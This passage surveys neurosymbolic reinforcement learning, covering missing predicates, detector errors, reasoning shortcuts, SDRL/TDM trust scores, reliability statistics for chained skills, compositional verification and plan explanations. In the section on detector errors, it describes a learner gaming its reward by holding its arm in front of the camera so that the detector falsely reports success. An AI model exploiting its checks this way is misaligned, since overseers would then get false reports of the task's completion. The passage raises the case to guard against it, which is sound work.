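### Conditions without a symbol

Some conditions can't appear in any operator because the planner has no predicate for them. In RAPid-Learn's harder rubber test, the policy learned to stand one block from the rubber tree, place the tap next to the tree and extract the rubber. The planner has predicates for what the agent holds, what it faces and whether an object is floating, and it can count objects, but it has no predicate for standing one block from a tree.

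From that position the agent faces an empty cell, as it does in many other places on the 12-by-12 grid. The learner can tell these places apart because its sensor detects the nearest objects in eight directions. Goel and colleagues reasonably present the result as a strength of their method, because the agent solved a problem that its planner could not represent.

The missing predicate does little harm in this test because the policy moves the agent to the right place by itself. The predicate would matter for a skill that has to start there. The planner's state description would include only that the agent faces an empty cell, and the skill would sometimes work and sometimes fail with identical entries in the log.

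SPOTTER has similar gaps. Its predicate "blocked" applies only to doors, so the planner can't represent a ball in front of the key. SPOTTER also has no predicate for the door's position, so a sufficiently general operator could still appear usable after the door moved and the skill stopped working.

The best sign of a missing predicate is a skill that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails from the same symbolic state. In a deterministic world, this proves that the predicates omit something relevant or that the detector made a mistake. Chance could also explain it if the world has randomness, so the tester then needs repeated runs. Comparing the raw states behind the successes and failures may reveal the cause. For the rubber tree, the comparison would show a difference in distance to the tree, and a person could add a predicate for it.

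### Errors in the detector

SPOTTER's gridworld supplies its facts directly, so the planner never has to deal with a misread image. A detector that works from camera images will make mistakes, and long descriptions are especially vulnerable. Suppose a detector reads each fact correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads a whole list correctly is

7 facts: 0.99⁷ ≈ 93%

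145 facts: 0.99¹⁴⁵ ≈ 23%

The planner would then miss more than three quarters of its opportunities to use the operator with 145 preconditions. Real errors tend to occur together, since one shadow can affect many facts, so the planner could actually use a larger share of those opportunities. Even so, a shorter list of preconditions is safer and easier to read.

Errors in the effects are more dangerous because the learner can exploit them. It gets its reward when the detector reports that the subgoal has been reached, even if it hasn't. For example, if a robot's arm blocks its camera's view of the ball, the detector might report that the door is clear. The learner could then get the full reward by holding the arm in front of the camera.

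A low average error rate therefore gives little reassurance, because a detector might be right on 99% of ordinary images but wrong almost every time this skill stops. The builder should measure the detector's errors on the states in which the trained skill ends, and compare its output with something the learner could not exploit during training, such as the simulator's own record or a camera at a different angle.

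### Right answers from wrong concepts

A system can also get every answer right while its concepts are wrong, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. This can happen when a neural network learns its predicates from the outcome of a task, without labels for the individual facts.

Suppose an agent can pass through a door only if the door is neither blocked nor locked. The detector sees images of the door, and the only label for each image is whether the agent got through. There are four possible situations:

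| Blocked | Locked | Agent gets through |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |

The agent gets through only in the first situation, so the detector has to describe that one correctly. It can describe each of the other three in any of three ways without contradicting a label. So 3³ = 27 detectors fit the labels perfectly, but only one has both concepts right.

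One of the other 26 swaps "blocked" and "locked". It always predicts correctly whether the agent can get through, but when a ball blocks an unlocked door, the planner sends the agent to fetch a key. An auditor who reads the log will see a sensible plan for a locked door, and will find the error only by comparing the facts with the picture.

Labels for what happens after an action would help, but more labels of the same kind wouldn't. Using the key solves the problem only if the door is locked and not blocked, and moving the ball solves it only if the door is blocked and not locked. If the rules for these two actions are correct, a detector that has to fit both results can't mix up "locked" and "blocked". Labelling some images by hand would also prevent the mix-up.

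*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses rules about change in much this way. Its network learns to recognise things such as walls, doors and the agent in images of two gridworld games. Each recorded run has labels for general statements, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal, but not for individual facts. The network also has to satisfy a set of written rules. One is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, the cell to its right must be a wall.

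The network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about walls. If it marks the agent as absent from every cell, the rule never applies and so is never violated. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by letting the rule change only the network's predictions about the wall, not those about the agent. They report that their system recognises concepts much more accurately than the two alternatives they tested, and that its plans are more robust as a result.

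However, their method needs complete and correct rules for how the world changes, which a system that has just reached an impasse often lacks. Their planner also uses only the first image and predicts the rest, so a mistake in that image can affect the whole plan.

### Predicates from people and from data

When people write the predicates, a reviewer can check their meaning before training, and a safety rule can use them from the start. However, people leave things out, as in the rubber tree example. Learning the predicates from data can fill such gaps, but then someone has to work out what each one means.

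*Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) describes a program that learns predicates from demonstrations of three simulated robot tasks: building, pouring and painting. For each pair of object types, the program collects measurements such as the position of a cup relative to a tray. It keeps only measurements that stay the same from one step to the next, groups similar ones, and turns each group into a candidate predicate. The predicate is true when a new measurement is close enough to the group.

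The program then chooses a set of candidates that divides the demonstrations into many short stages without requiring too many operators:

score = number of stages − α × number of operators

The constant α determines how much each extra operator counts against the set. The program also rejects a set that allows a shorter plan than the demonstrated one, on the assumption that the demonstrations are optimal and that a shorter plan means a predicate is missing.

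The researchers named each predicate by overlaying images of the states in which it was true, which gave names like "cup on tray" and "lid next to box". The operators are far easier to read than SPOTTER's. Before a block can be painted, for instance, the closed gripper must be at the brush, the brush must be in the painting position, and the brush and block must differ in colour. After painting, the brush and block match in colour.

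The evidence for readability is that Keller and colleagues could name all the predicates themselves. They didn't test whether other people could use the names to predict what the robot would do. A name can also suggest more than the predicate measures. "Cup on tray" depends on the relative position of the two objects, so it could be true while the gripper is still holding the cup in that spot.

An operator learned from demonstrations has as its preconditions all the facts that held every time the demonstrations showed the same effects, including irrelevant facts that happened to hold every time. The demonstrations contain only successful behaviour, so they give no direct evidence of where a skill fails.

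Lorang and colleagues train their system on as few as five demonstrations, and its predicates come from a person's judgment of images. The person labels each skill and decides whether two images show the same situation. A logic solver then looks for the simplest set of predicates and operators that explains how the situations are connected. The method assumes that the person recorded these connections completely and correctly.

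That assumption is demanding because two different situations can look the same. If a person matches a picture of a tight screw with one of a loose screw, nothing requires the solver to create a predicate for tightness. Lorang and colleagues expect that a few more situations and image pairs will usually be enough to add a missing predicate such as "screwed", but somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

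Predicates written by people are the better choice for anything a safety rule mentions, because the rule can then keep the same meaning when the system retrains its detector. Learned predicates are more useful for the many task details that nobody thought to write down, provided that a person checks them against images before relying on their names.

### Testing the description

Sarathy and colleagues assume that their hand-written operators describe the attached skills correctly. For a learned operator, a tester should check whether the skill produces the operator's stated effects from every state that meets the preconditions.

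The tester first chooses starting states that meet the preconditions, including states that never occurred in training. In a small gridworld, a program can try them all. Suppose the left-hand room has 25 cells, the ball is in front of the door, and the key is on the floor. The agent and the key can occupy the other 24 cells in 24 × 23 ways, and the agent can face in four directions:

24 × 23 × 4 = 2,208 starting states

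If the world is deterministic, one run from each state is enough to check the description completely for that room. With a robot, the tester can only test a sample of cases, and how far to trust the result depends on the number of runs. The sample should vary details the predicates leave out, such as distances, lighting and the exact position of the door.

The next step is to run the skill under a time limit and compare every predicate before and after, including those that don't appear in the operator. In a simulator, one can also compare the raw states. The result below is invented. It uses SPOTTER's puzzle with the emergency exit from the shielding example added and the shield switched off. The agent starts out holding the key.

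| Fact | Before | After | What the operator claims | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blocked(door) | True | False | False afterwards | Correct |
| holding(agent, key) | True | False | False afterwards | Correct |
| locked(door) | True | True | True afterwards | Correct |
| blocked(exit) | False | True | Unknown | Harmful side effect |
| Ball lies in front of the key | No | Yes | No predicate | Possible missing predicate |

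This run would have passed a test that checked only the stated effects. The fourth line shows why the tester should compare all the predicates, and the fifth shows why the raw states matter too.

Random samples can miss a rare failure, so the tester should also search for counterexamples. The Q-table is a good place to start, since the states with the lowest values are the most likely to fail. In the example with an average of 0.905, the tester would check the tenth state first. When a run fails, the tester can change one detail of the starting state at a time until the skill works, which helps isolate the cause.

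Testing states just outside the preconditions can also show which preconditions are unnecessary. If the skill works when the agent faces something other than object 15, the precondition of facing object 15 is unnecessary, and removing it makes the operator shorter and more useful.

If an existing predicate separates the skill's failures from its successes, it belongs in the preconditions. If no predicate does, someone has to add one that does or restrict where the system may use the skill. If the detector's facts disagree with the simulator, the builder should repair the detector before changing the operator.

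Lorang and colleagues describe a correction of this kind in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*. A robot has a general operator for reaching any location, but it fails to reach the table because a door is closed. The system first excludes only the table from the general operator, so the robot can still plan to reach a chair or the kitchen. Once the robot has reached the table with the door open, the system writes a separate operator for reaching the table, with open(door) as a precondition.

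It is cautious to narrow the operator first and widen it later, but the system then treats the new operator as valid after one success, which is too little evidence. The light may also have been on when the robot reached the table, and one run isn't enough to tell whether that mattered. After any correction, the tester should repeat the search from new starting states, because the revised operator will fit the runs that led to it.

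## Measuring whether a skill is reliable enough to plan with

An operator can correctly describe what a skill does when it works without specifying how often it works. A planner that uses only preconditions and effects therefore cannot distinguish a skill that succeeds half the time from one that never fails. SDRL, which Lyu and colleagues tested on *Montezuma's Revenge*, scores each subtask so that the planner can make this distinction. The same group later presented this score as a measure of trust.

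### How SDRL turns success into a score

SDRL's planner has no goal such as "open the door". It only has to find a plan that beats the previous one:

quality(new plan) > quality(previous plan)

The quality of a plan is the sum of a learned value, ρ(s, o), for each subtask *o* that the plan uses in symbolic state *s*. The system repeats four steps:

1. The planner looks for a plan with a higher quality than the last. If there is none, the program stops and returns the best plan so far.
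2. The controller practises each subtask in the plan. In the Atari game it gets a reward of 1 for completing the subtask and −1 for losing a life.
3. The meta-controller takes the subtask's success rate over the previous 100 episodes and converts it into a score.
4. The scores change the values of ρ, and the planner searches again.

The conversion in the third step is a simple rule:

score = −ψ if the success rate is below 0.9

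score = the reward that the subtask earns from the environment if the rate is 0.9 or more

The penalty ψ is 100 in the Atari experiment. Subtasks that pass the threshold score −10 there (presumably unless the game itself rewards them), which favours shorter plans.

An untried subtask starts with a very high value, so almost any plan that includes one beats the current plan. Once the agent has practised the subtask, its actual score replaces this default. The planner then drops subtasks that score badly and can combine the rest with others. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent took about 500,000 samples to first put together three subtasks that led to the key, and it kept trying new ones until it reached the door.

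The meta-controller updates ρ by R-learning, a relative of Q-learning that aims for a high average reward per step. Once the learning has settled, and with V(s) for the best value available in state *s*,

ρ(s, o) = score(o) + V(next state) − V(s)

Each intermediate V in a plan is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the first and last remain. Plans that begin in the same state and end where no further subtask is available are therefore ranked only by the sum of their scores.

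### TDM's objective and its program

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TDM*, keep this design and rename the meta-controller a "trust evaluator". The plan's quality becomes its trust score. They argue that people trust things that behave as expected, that trust comes from minimising perceived risk, and that a reliable success rate achieves this. For a plan of *n* subtasks, their stated objective is

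maximise (1/n) × (sum of the subtasks' success rates), subject to I(plan) > δ

Here I stands for an oracle that rates how interpretable a plan is, and δ is the lowest acceptable rating.

The program doesn't compute either part of this. It doesn't rate interpretability and relies on the symbolic notation to make every plan interpretable. It ranks plans by their summed scores instead of their average success rate. The success rate only determines whether a subtask passes the threshold, so a subtask that works 91% of the time gets the same score as one that always works, if both earn the same reward.

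The planner can still choose a plan when one of its subtasks fails the threshold. Suppose one plan earns 400 points but includes an unreliable subtask that earns nothing itself, and another earns 200 points using only reliable subtasks. If the penalty ψ is 100, the first plan scores 300, so the planner picks it. To rule out every plan with an unreliable subtask, a builder would have to set ψ above the largest reward any plan could earn.

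### What the two theorems assume

Both papers prove that if R-learning converges, this loop stops if and only if a best plan exists, and the plan it returns is the best one.

The convergence condition is hard to meet because the values of ρ can settle only if the scores do, and the scores depend on neural networks that are still training. For example, when the skull subtask's success rate collapsed, its score did too. The theorems don't show that the networks will stop changing.

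There may also be no best plan. If the agent can repeat a loop of subtasks and gain reward each time, it can improve any plan by adding another lap. One of the test environments has a coupon worth 10 points that the agent can collect only once. If the coupon reappeared and the agent could return to it in fewer than ten moves, losing one point per move, the program would never finish.

"Best" here refers to the total score in the human-written symbolic model, assuming the detector is right. The best plan can still fail half the time, because each subtask only has to succeed in 90% of attempts.

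### Taxi, Grid World and Montezuma's Revenge

In the Taxi test, a taxi on a small grid can pick up a passenger, deliver them and collect a coupon. It loses one point per move. Delivery earns 50 points in the first of ten 2,000-episode stages, and five points fewer in each stage after that. In the first seven stages, the best policy is to collect the coupon and deliver the passenger. From the eighth stage, when delivery earns 15 points or less, it is better to collect only the coupon.

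TDM learned the best policy in all ten stages, averaged over ten runs. Q-learning was faster in the first stage but often missed the best policy, and it did not adapt when the best policy changed. In SDRL's version of the test, PEORL had delivery as a fixed goal and also kept delivering the passenger. Lyu and colleagues count this as a failure because PEORL earned less reward, though a passenger would probably prefer to be delivered.

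The Grid World test comes closer to measuring reliability. The agent has to cross a room, grab a doorknob, turn it and push the door. Each of the last three actions can fail, which loses the agent ten points. The floor also has bumpers that take away an extra 15 or 30 points, and the planner's model omits them. TDM learned to avoid the bumpers and open the door reliably, and it did so faster and with less variation than Q-learning. A planner that didn't learn kept choosing the shortest route and failing at the door.

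This is an advantage of scoring subtasks by experience, since nobody had to add the bumpers to the model. But the system stores what it learned about them as low values of ρ for certain moves. An auditor can see that the planner avoids a cell but has to examine the environment to find out why.

For *Montezuma's Revenge*, TDM reports the same outcome as SDRL for each of the 13 subtasks, so the two papers probably amount to one piece of evidence:

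| Subtasks | Success | Part of the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7, from the middle platform to the key and on to the right door | 100% | Yes |
| 8, from the lower right ladder to the left of the skull | Reached 0.9, then fell to 0 | No |
| 9 and 10, from the skull to the key and to the door without the key | Reached the threshold | No |
| 11–13, longer routes to and from the key | Poor | No |

The papers count ten subtasks as learned, but this includes the skull subtask, and only nine were still reliable at the end. Subtasks 9 and 10 were also reliable, and the planner left them out because the best plan did not require them. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless list them among the subtasks that TDM dropped for a low trust score.

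### Why the score doesn't measure trust

None of these experiments involved human participants. In a table, the TDM paper rates the system's explanations as strongly "persuasive" and the hierarchical Q-network's as weakly so, but the researchers assigned these ratings themselves. Their list of future work includes letting laypeople follow the system's behaviour and give feedback.

The argument from perceived risk also has a gap. A higher success rate lowers the actual risk, but perceived risk depends on what people know. Someone who has seen one spectacular failure may distrust a system that works 99% of the time.

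The Taxi test shows that the score can differ greatly from what a user would call trust. In the eighth stage, the taxi could drive to the passenger's destination as well as before, but the planner did not choose the plan to deliver the passenger because delivery earned less. The default score for untried subtasks is even stranger, since a plan made up of them gets the highest trust score. That default is a sensible way to encourage exploration in a video game, but on a robot in use, an untried skill should start with a low score.

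A person can understand a subtask that the agent can't carry out. Subtask 13, for example, is to go from the lower right ladder to the right door with the key, which is clear to anyone who has seen the room. But Lyu and colleagues also treat subtasks that the agent can't carry out as uninterpretable, on the grounds that they don't contribute to any interpretable plan. By this rule, the skull subtask would have become interpretable when its success rate reached the threshold and uninterpretable when the rate fell, although its description never changed.

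The rule also discards information that an auditor needs. A clear statement that the agent can't reach the door from the ladder is one of the most useful things a symbolic description can provide, and classifying it as "uninterpretable" makes it harder to find.

The researchers acknowledge that interpretability can create unwarranted trust in unreliable agents. They hypothesise that the score will help by justifying why the system kept some plans and abandoned others. Testing this would require a study in which people have to decide when to rely on the system. Until someone runs one, "performance score" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

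### A good average can hide a weak plan

Even as a measure of performance, TDM's stated objective has a serious flaw. Suppose a plan has seven subtasks, six of which always work and one of which works 30% of the time:

average = (6 × 1.0 + 0.3) / 7 = 0.9

The plan needs all seven subtasks, so it succeeds only 30% of the time. Adding more easy subtasks would raise the average further but wouldn't make the plan more likely to work.

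The threshold in the program repairs part of this, because the subtask at 0.3 incurs the penalty. It doesn't help with a plan whose subtasks are all slightly unreliable. If failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives the last column:

| Success rates of seven subtasks | Average | All at 0.9 or more | Plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six at 1.0, one at 0.3 | 0.90 | No | 30% |
| All at 0.9 | 0.90 | Yes | 48% |
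| Six at 1.0, one at 0.9 | 0.99 | Yes | 90% |
| All at 0.985 | 0.985 | Yes | 90% |

For a seven-step plan to work 90% of the time, each subtask needs a success rate of about 0.985, since 0.9^(1/7) ≈ 0.985. The right threshold therefore depends on the length of the plan, but TDM uses 0.9 for every subtask, based on "empirical performance observations". The seven subtasks in the Atari plan all reached 100%, so the fixed threshold caused no problem there.

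### What 100 attempts can establish

A success rate is also only an estimate. If a skill succeeds in a share *p* of *n* attempts, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range of plausible values for its true rate:

( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, 90 successes in 100 attempts give a range of about 0.83 to 0.94. A plan that needs seven independent skills would work 27% of the time if every skill's success rate were at the lower end, and 65% if every rate were at the upper end. All seven are unlikely to be at the same end, but a planner that treats each rate as exactly 0.9 ignores this uncertainty.

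SDRL's way of counting adds two further problems. The policy keeps learning during the 100 episodes, so the attempts come from slightly different policies. The system also checks the rate repeatedly, which gives a mediocre skill many chances to pass. A skill with a true success rate of 85% has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least 90 times in any given 100 attempts, and about a 65% chance of doing so at least once in ten separate batches. SDRL withdraws the good score when the rate drops again, but a builder who freezes the policy when it passes may keep one that passed by luck. It is better to freeze the policy first and then test it on new attempts, with the number fixed in advance.

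High reliability takes many attempts to demonstrate. A skill with a true success rate of 0.985 has a probability of 0.985ⁿ of succeeding on all *n* attempts. This probability falls below 5% at 199 attempts, so a tester needs about 200 consecutive successes to be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 0.985. The 100% success rates in *Montezuma's Revenge* come from windows of 100 episodes. On their own, these windows can't rule out a failure rate of about 3% per subtask, which would reduce the success rate of the seven-step plan to about 81%.

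Testing a whole plan often takes fewer runs than testing each skill separately. To be 95% confident that a plan works at least 90% of the time, a tester needs 29 runs without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Reaching the same conclusion from separate tests of seven skills takes about 330 runs without a failure for each skill, or more than 2,300 in total, because the tester has to guard against an error in any of the seven tests. Separate tests are worth the extra runs when the planner will use the skills in many different plans, as it does in these systems. For a plan with serious consequences, it makes sense to test both the individual skills and the whole plan.

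### When failures are linked

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the success of one skill doesn't change the odds for the next. The formula that always holds is

P(plan succeeds) = P(first works) × P(second works after the first) × …

A plan's success depends on how often each skill succeeds in the situations where the skills before it leave the agent. Testing a skill from randomly chosen starting states can give a much higher or lower success rate.

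Shared causes of failure can make a plan more reliable than the product of its skills' success rates suggests. Suppose a robot's seven skills all fail when the light is off, which is 10% of the time, and always work when it is on. Each skill succeeds 90% of the time, and so does a plan that uses all seven, because if the first skill works, the light must be on and the others will work too. Multiplying the seven success rates gives only 48%.

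Handovers between skills can make a plan much less reliable. A skill that works from nine out of ten starting states would have a success rate of about 0.9 when tested from random states, even if the previous skill always stops in the tenth. False preconditions have the same effect. To catch these problems, a tester should start each run where the previous skill stopped and record the success rate for each pair of consecutive skills.

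*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) makes a related assumption when it estimates the probability that a whole skill runs safely. For each possible run of the skill, it multiplies the probabilities that the individual actions are safe, then averages over the runs. The multiplication assumes that the safety of each step is independent of the others once the states and actions are known. A smeared camera lens that isn't represented in the state would violate this assumption, because it could make every step dangerous at once.

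### Deriving each skill's requirement from the task

A builder can work out how reliable each skill must be from the reliability the whole task needs, rather than using one threshold for every skill. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

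Each skill has a set of entry states, a set of exit states, a time limit and a required success probability p. From every entry state, the skill must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p. For any two skills, either all the exit states of the first must be entry states of the second, or none can be.

The high-level model is a small map of the task, in which using a skill leads to the next point with probability p and to failure otherwise. The researchers prove that if every skill meets its requirement, the real system succeeds at least as often as the model predicts.

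Multiplying the three skills' required success probabilities gives a lower bound on the probability that all three succeed, even if their outcomes aren't independent. This is because wherever the first skill stops, the second still succeeds with at least its required probability, and the same holds for the third. Each entry state specifies everything about the world, including whether the light is on, so a skill that fails in the dark either misses its requirement or has to exclude dark rooms from its entry states.

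The blocked door makes a convenient example. The plan has five steps: move the ball, go to the key, pick it up, go to the door and use the key. Suppose the whole task must succeed 95% of the time and each of the four existing skills is known to succeed at least 99.5% of the time. The new skill then needs

0.95 / 0.995⁴ ≈ 0.969

If the lower bounds for the existing skills were only 98.5%, the new skill would need a success rate of 0.95 / 0.985⁴ ≈ 1.009, which is more than 100%. Training the new skill could not guarantee 95% with those bounds, so the builder would have to improve or retest the old skills first.

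When there are several routes to the goal, an optimiser chooses the route and the requirements together to minimise the sum of the requirements. The system then trains the skill that is furthest below its requirement, estimates that skill's success rate from 300 runs, and runs the optimiser again. If a skill uses up its training budget, the system treats the skill's current success rate as its maximum.

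Neary and colleagues tested this in a MiniGrid labyrinth with 12 possible skills, most of them for crossing a room. Any action had a 10% chance of turning into a different one, some rooms contained lava, and the task had to succeed 95% of the time. The system first planned the shortest route, which went through the lava rooms. One of the skills on this route needed a 97% success rate but reached only 88% within its limit of 500,000 training steps. The system then switched to a longer route around the lava with five skills at 99% each, which multiply to 95.1% and so met the overall requirement. It never trained the skills it didn't need.

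The predicted success rate stayed close to the measured one throughout. When the agent saw only camera-like images of its surroundings, the lava skill reached 0.94. The system predicted an overall rate of 0.91, four points short of the target, and again changed its route. This kind of self-assessment is useful because the system can change a plan that it predicts will fall short.

Training took less than two million steps, compared with about 30 million for a single learner. The researchers call this comparison unfair because their system had the entry and exit states beforehand. They also built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. By the fourth, the system had learned every skill it needed and could predict, before taking a step there, that it would meet the requirement.

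The proof's main condition is that a skill meets its requirement from every entry state, but the 300 runs start from randomly sampled entry states, so they only estimate its average success rate. The researchers describe these as rough estimates, particularly in a version of the labyrinth where a ball rolls freely and has infinitely many starting positions. The estimates also have sampling error. A skill that succeeds in 297 of 300 runs has a measured rate of 0.99 and a 95% interval of about 0.97 to 0.997. If five skills were each at the lower end, the guaranteed rate would be about 86% instead of 95%.

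People also have to supply the list of skills and their entry and exit states. Neary and colleagues point out that SPOTTER learns operators similar to their subtasks but cannot divide a required success probability among them. The two approaches would complement each other, but a discovered skill's entry states would be its learned preconditions, which may be wrong.

### Proofs for individual skills

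Later work replaces the sampled estimate with a stronger guarantee. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each policy together with a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. V is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the skill can start, and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Its expected value falls with each step until the skill reaches its target. Together, these conditions mean that V has at most a 1/λ chance of rising to λ along the way. With λ = 100, the skill has at most a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state.

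The certificate covers every starting state in the region, including those that test runs would miss. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a tighter bound than earlier work, which matters because small failure probabilities add up over a long plan. Their method requires knowledge of how the system moves and responds to random disturbances, and it assumes that small changes in the state have small effects. As with shields, this knowledge is hard to supply when the world has just changed.

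*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) also trains a policy for each room and then computes a planner on top. The neural network policies are too large for that computation, so the method first distils each one into a simpler policy. The guarantee for the simpler policy is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its estimated value is very likely to be within a stated error of the true value.

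Tools for checking neural policies are most mature for single decisions, such as whether an agent will ever choose "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Methods that cover whole runs scale poorly and have no standard benchmarks, and rare failures over long runs remain an open problem.

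Some tools in the survey map the region where a policy makes unsafe choices, which would help in writing preconditions. On one benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method covered about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. A builder could use the sampling method to find the worst starting states and focus test runs on them, though the previous skill could still end in an unsafe state that the method missed.

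## Explaining behaviour and tracing a failure to its source

A success rate shows how often a skill fails but not why. When an agent does something unexpected, a person can find some of the reasons in the plan and its records, but others are in the learned policy, where they are not written down.

### Which questions the plan can answer

The table sorts some questions about the blocked door by where a person would look for the answer.

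| Question | Where to look | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the system learn this skill? | The diagnosis record | The planner found no plan, because no operator made blocked(door) false |
| Why is the skill in this plan? | The preconditions of later operators | The agent can go to the door only if nothing blocks it |
| Why doesn't the agent fetch the key first? | A new search with that order | The plan would take two more steps |
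| Why did the agent turn left before it dropped the ball? | The policy | Turning left had the highest estimated value |
| What would it do with the ball somewhere new? | A test run | Unknown until someone runs the skill there |

An auditor can check the first three answers, because they rest on the facts and operators that the planner used. The fourth is accurate but not very useful, because SPOTTER's Q-table shows only that turning left scored higher than turning right. Those scores condense many training steps and don't explain why left scored higher.

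Readable rules may explain only part of a decision. In LENS, the *Seaquest* agent, rules first remove the skills that don't suit the situation, and a network can then choose among the rest. In one example from Emunds and colleagues, the rules remove surfacing, and the agent rescues divers because the network assigns that skill a value of 277.47 and fighting 273.32. The rules explain why the agent didn't surface, but not why rescuing divers scored about four points higher than fighting.

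An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the behaviour. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot controllers that write out their reasoning, distinguishes two standards. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the stated reasons cause the action, so a tester has to change them and see whether the action changes. A tester can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded runs alone. A plan can meet the stricter, mechanistic standard, since changing a fact such as blocked(door) in the planner's input changes the plan. Explanations that researchers fit to a network afterwards usually meet only the behavioural standard.

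### Why this plan and not another

People who question a plan mostly want it compared with an alternative. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three settings and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 compared the plan with some alternative. The most common question, asked 75 times, was why the plan included a certain action at all.

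Their method answers such a question by planning again:

1. The user asks, for example, why the agent doesn't pick up the key before it moves the ball.
2. The system turns the question into a constraint, here that picking up the key comes first.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model.
4. The planner solves the new problem, and the user compares the two plans.

The original plan for the blocked door has five steps, while the alternative takes seven. Even if the learned skill also works when the agent starts out holding the key, the agent would have to fetch the key twice, because it can carry only one object and the skill ends with its hands free. If the user isn't satisfied, they can add another constraint and repeat the process.

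Faithfulness is easy to check here because anyone can rerun both searches with the same planner and operators. But errors in those operators also affect the comparison. The count of seven steps, for example, is correct only if the learned operator describes its skill correctly.

Krarup and colleagues also assume that the user and the planner share essentially the same actions, preconditions and effects. That is reasonable for a hand-written model that people have used for months, but a newly learned operator is unfamiliar to everyone. In a project to automate drilling, users first asked how the planning model worked and questioned individual actions only once they understood it. Each new operator probably returns users to that first stage, so they need to see its description before a comparison of plans can help them.

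*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) extends the approach to plans that combine separate actions with continuous change. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) applies it to agents that follow a hand-written tree of goals. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to make coffee in the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including a preference for kitchen coffee over shop coffee. The explanation of why it took its own card instead of a colleague's has two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred its own. In tests on 1,000 random trees, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant once the full explanations had more than ten parts.

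### Fitting symbolic reasons to a policy

A neural policy has no operators to search, but people can still ask why it didn't do something else. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, answer in concepts that the user supplies, such as "the skull is on the left". A classifier learns to recognise each concept. If the user's alternative includes an action that fails, the system looks for a missing precondition:

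1. It lists every concept that is absent in the state where the action fails.
2. It tries the action in other states nearby.
3. Whenever the action works, it crosses off the concepts that are absent there too, since the action evidently doesn't need them.
4. It offers one of the remaining concepts as the explanation. If none remains, the user's list lacks the concept that matters.

Suppose the agent can't step forward because the ball is in the way. The absent concepts are "the agent holds the key", "the door is open" and "the cell ahead is free". The agent can step forward elsewhere without the key and with the door shut, so only the third concept remains as a possible explanation.

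Classifiers make mistakes, so the full method gives each concept a probability instead of ruling it out immediately. In tests on four impossible moves in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method found the right precondition every time, though the final probability was as low as 0.51 in one case. That concept was very common, so its presence whenever the action worked was weak evidence that the action needed it.

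This probability measures whether the game really has the precondition, not whether the policy took it into account. The avatar would fail if it walked into the skull, but a policy that jumps at every opportunity would avoid the skull without taking it into account. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent makes sound decisions given its own model of the task, an assumption that may not hold for a half-trained skill. They also warn that explanations in the user's own concepts could easily reinforce the user's confirmation bias.

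Rules can also describe the policy directly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Decision Making for Autonomous Agents*, Veronese (2026) reports learning logical rules from a driving agent's recorded behaviour. A planner that used the rules performed about as well as the original agent. She notes that the field lacks principled ways to check how closely such rules match a policy, and proposes measuring agreement, coverage and consistency across states. Agreement alone can mislead, because a rule for when to drop the ball might match the policy in 95% of the states where it applies but apply in only a third of all states.

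### Trees and programs that copy a network

Another approach is to train a readable model to imitate the whole policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) does this for networks that control five to seven simulated drones. The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions and fitted decision trees to them, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. On 20,000 other decisions, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time, compared with 78.2% when the input was raw observations. The improvement came from features the researchers designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, so people again had to supply the concepts.

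Small differences add up over a run. If disagreements are independent, the chance that a tree matches its network at every step is

0.979²⁰ ≈ 65% over 20 steps

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4% over 200 steps

Once the tree and the network choose different actions, they may face different situations. Farooq and Iqbal therefore checked their conclusions on the original networks. For seven drones, their analysis of the trees put the chance of a collision at at most 0.41%, and simulations with the networks gave 0.38%. This check matters more than the agreement rate if the tree is meant to support a safety claim.

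Agreement also counts every mismatch equally. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the learner's value estimates to measure how much worse the copy's actions are. In the notation of Q-learning, the loss in one state is

loss = q(s, network's action) − q(s, tree's action)

If the agent can turn either way with the ball, a mismatch doesn't reduce the reward, but a mismatch that drops the ball back in front of the door could lose all of it. The measure leaves out whatever the reward leaves out, so a copy that breaks a vase may show no loss.

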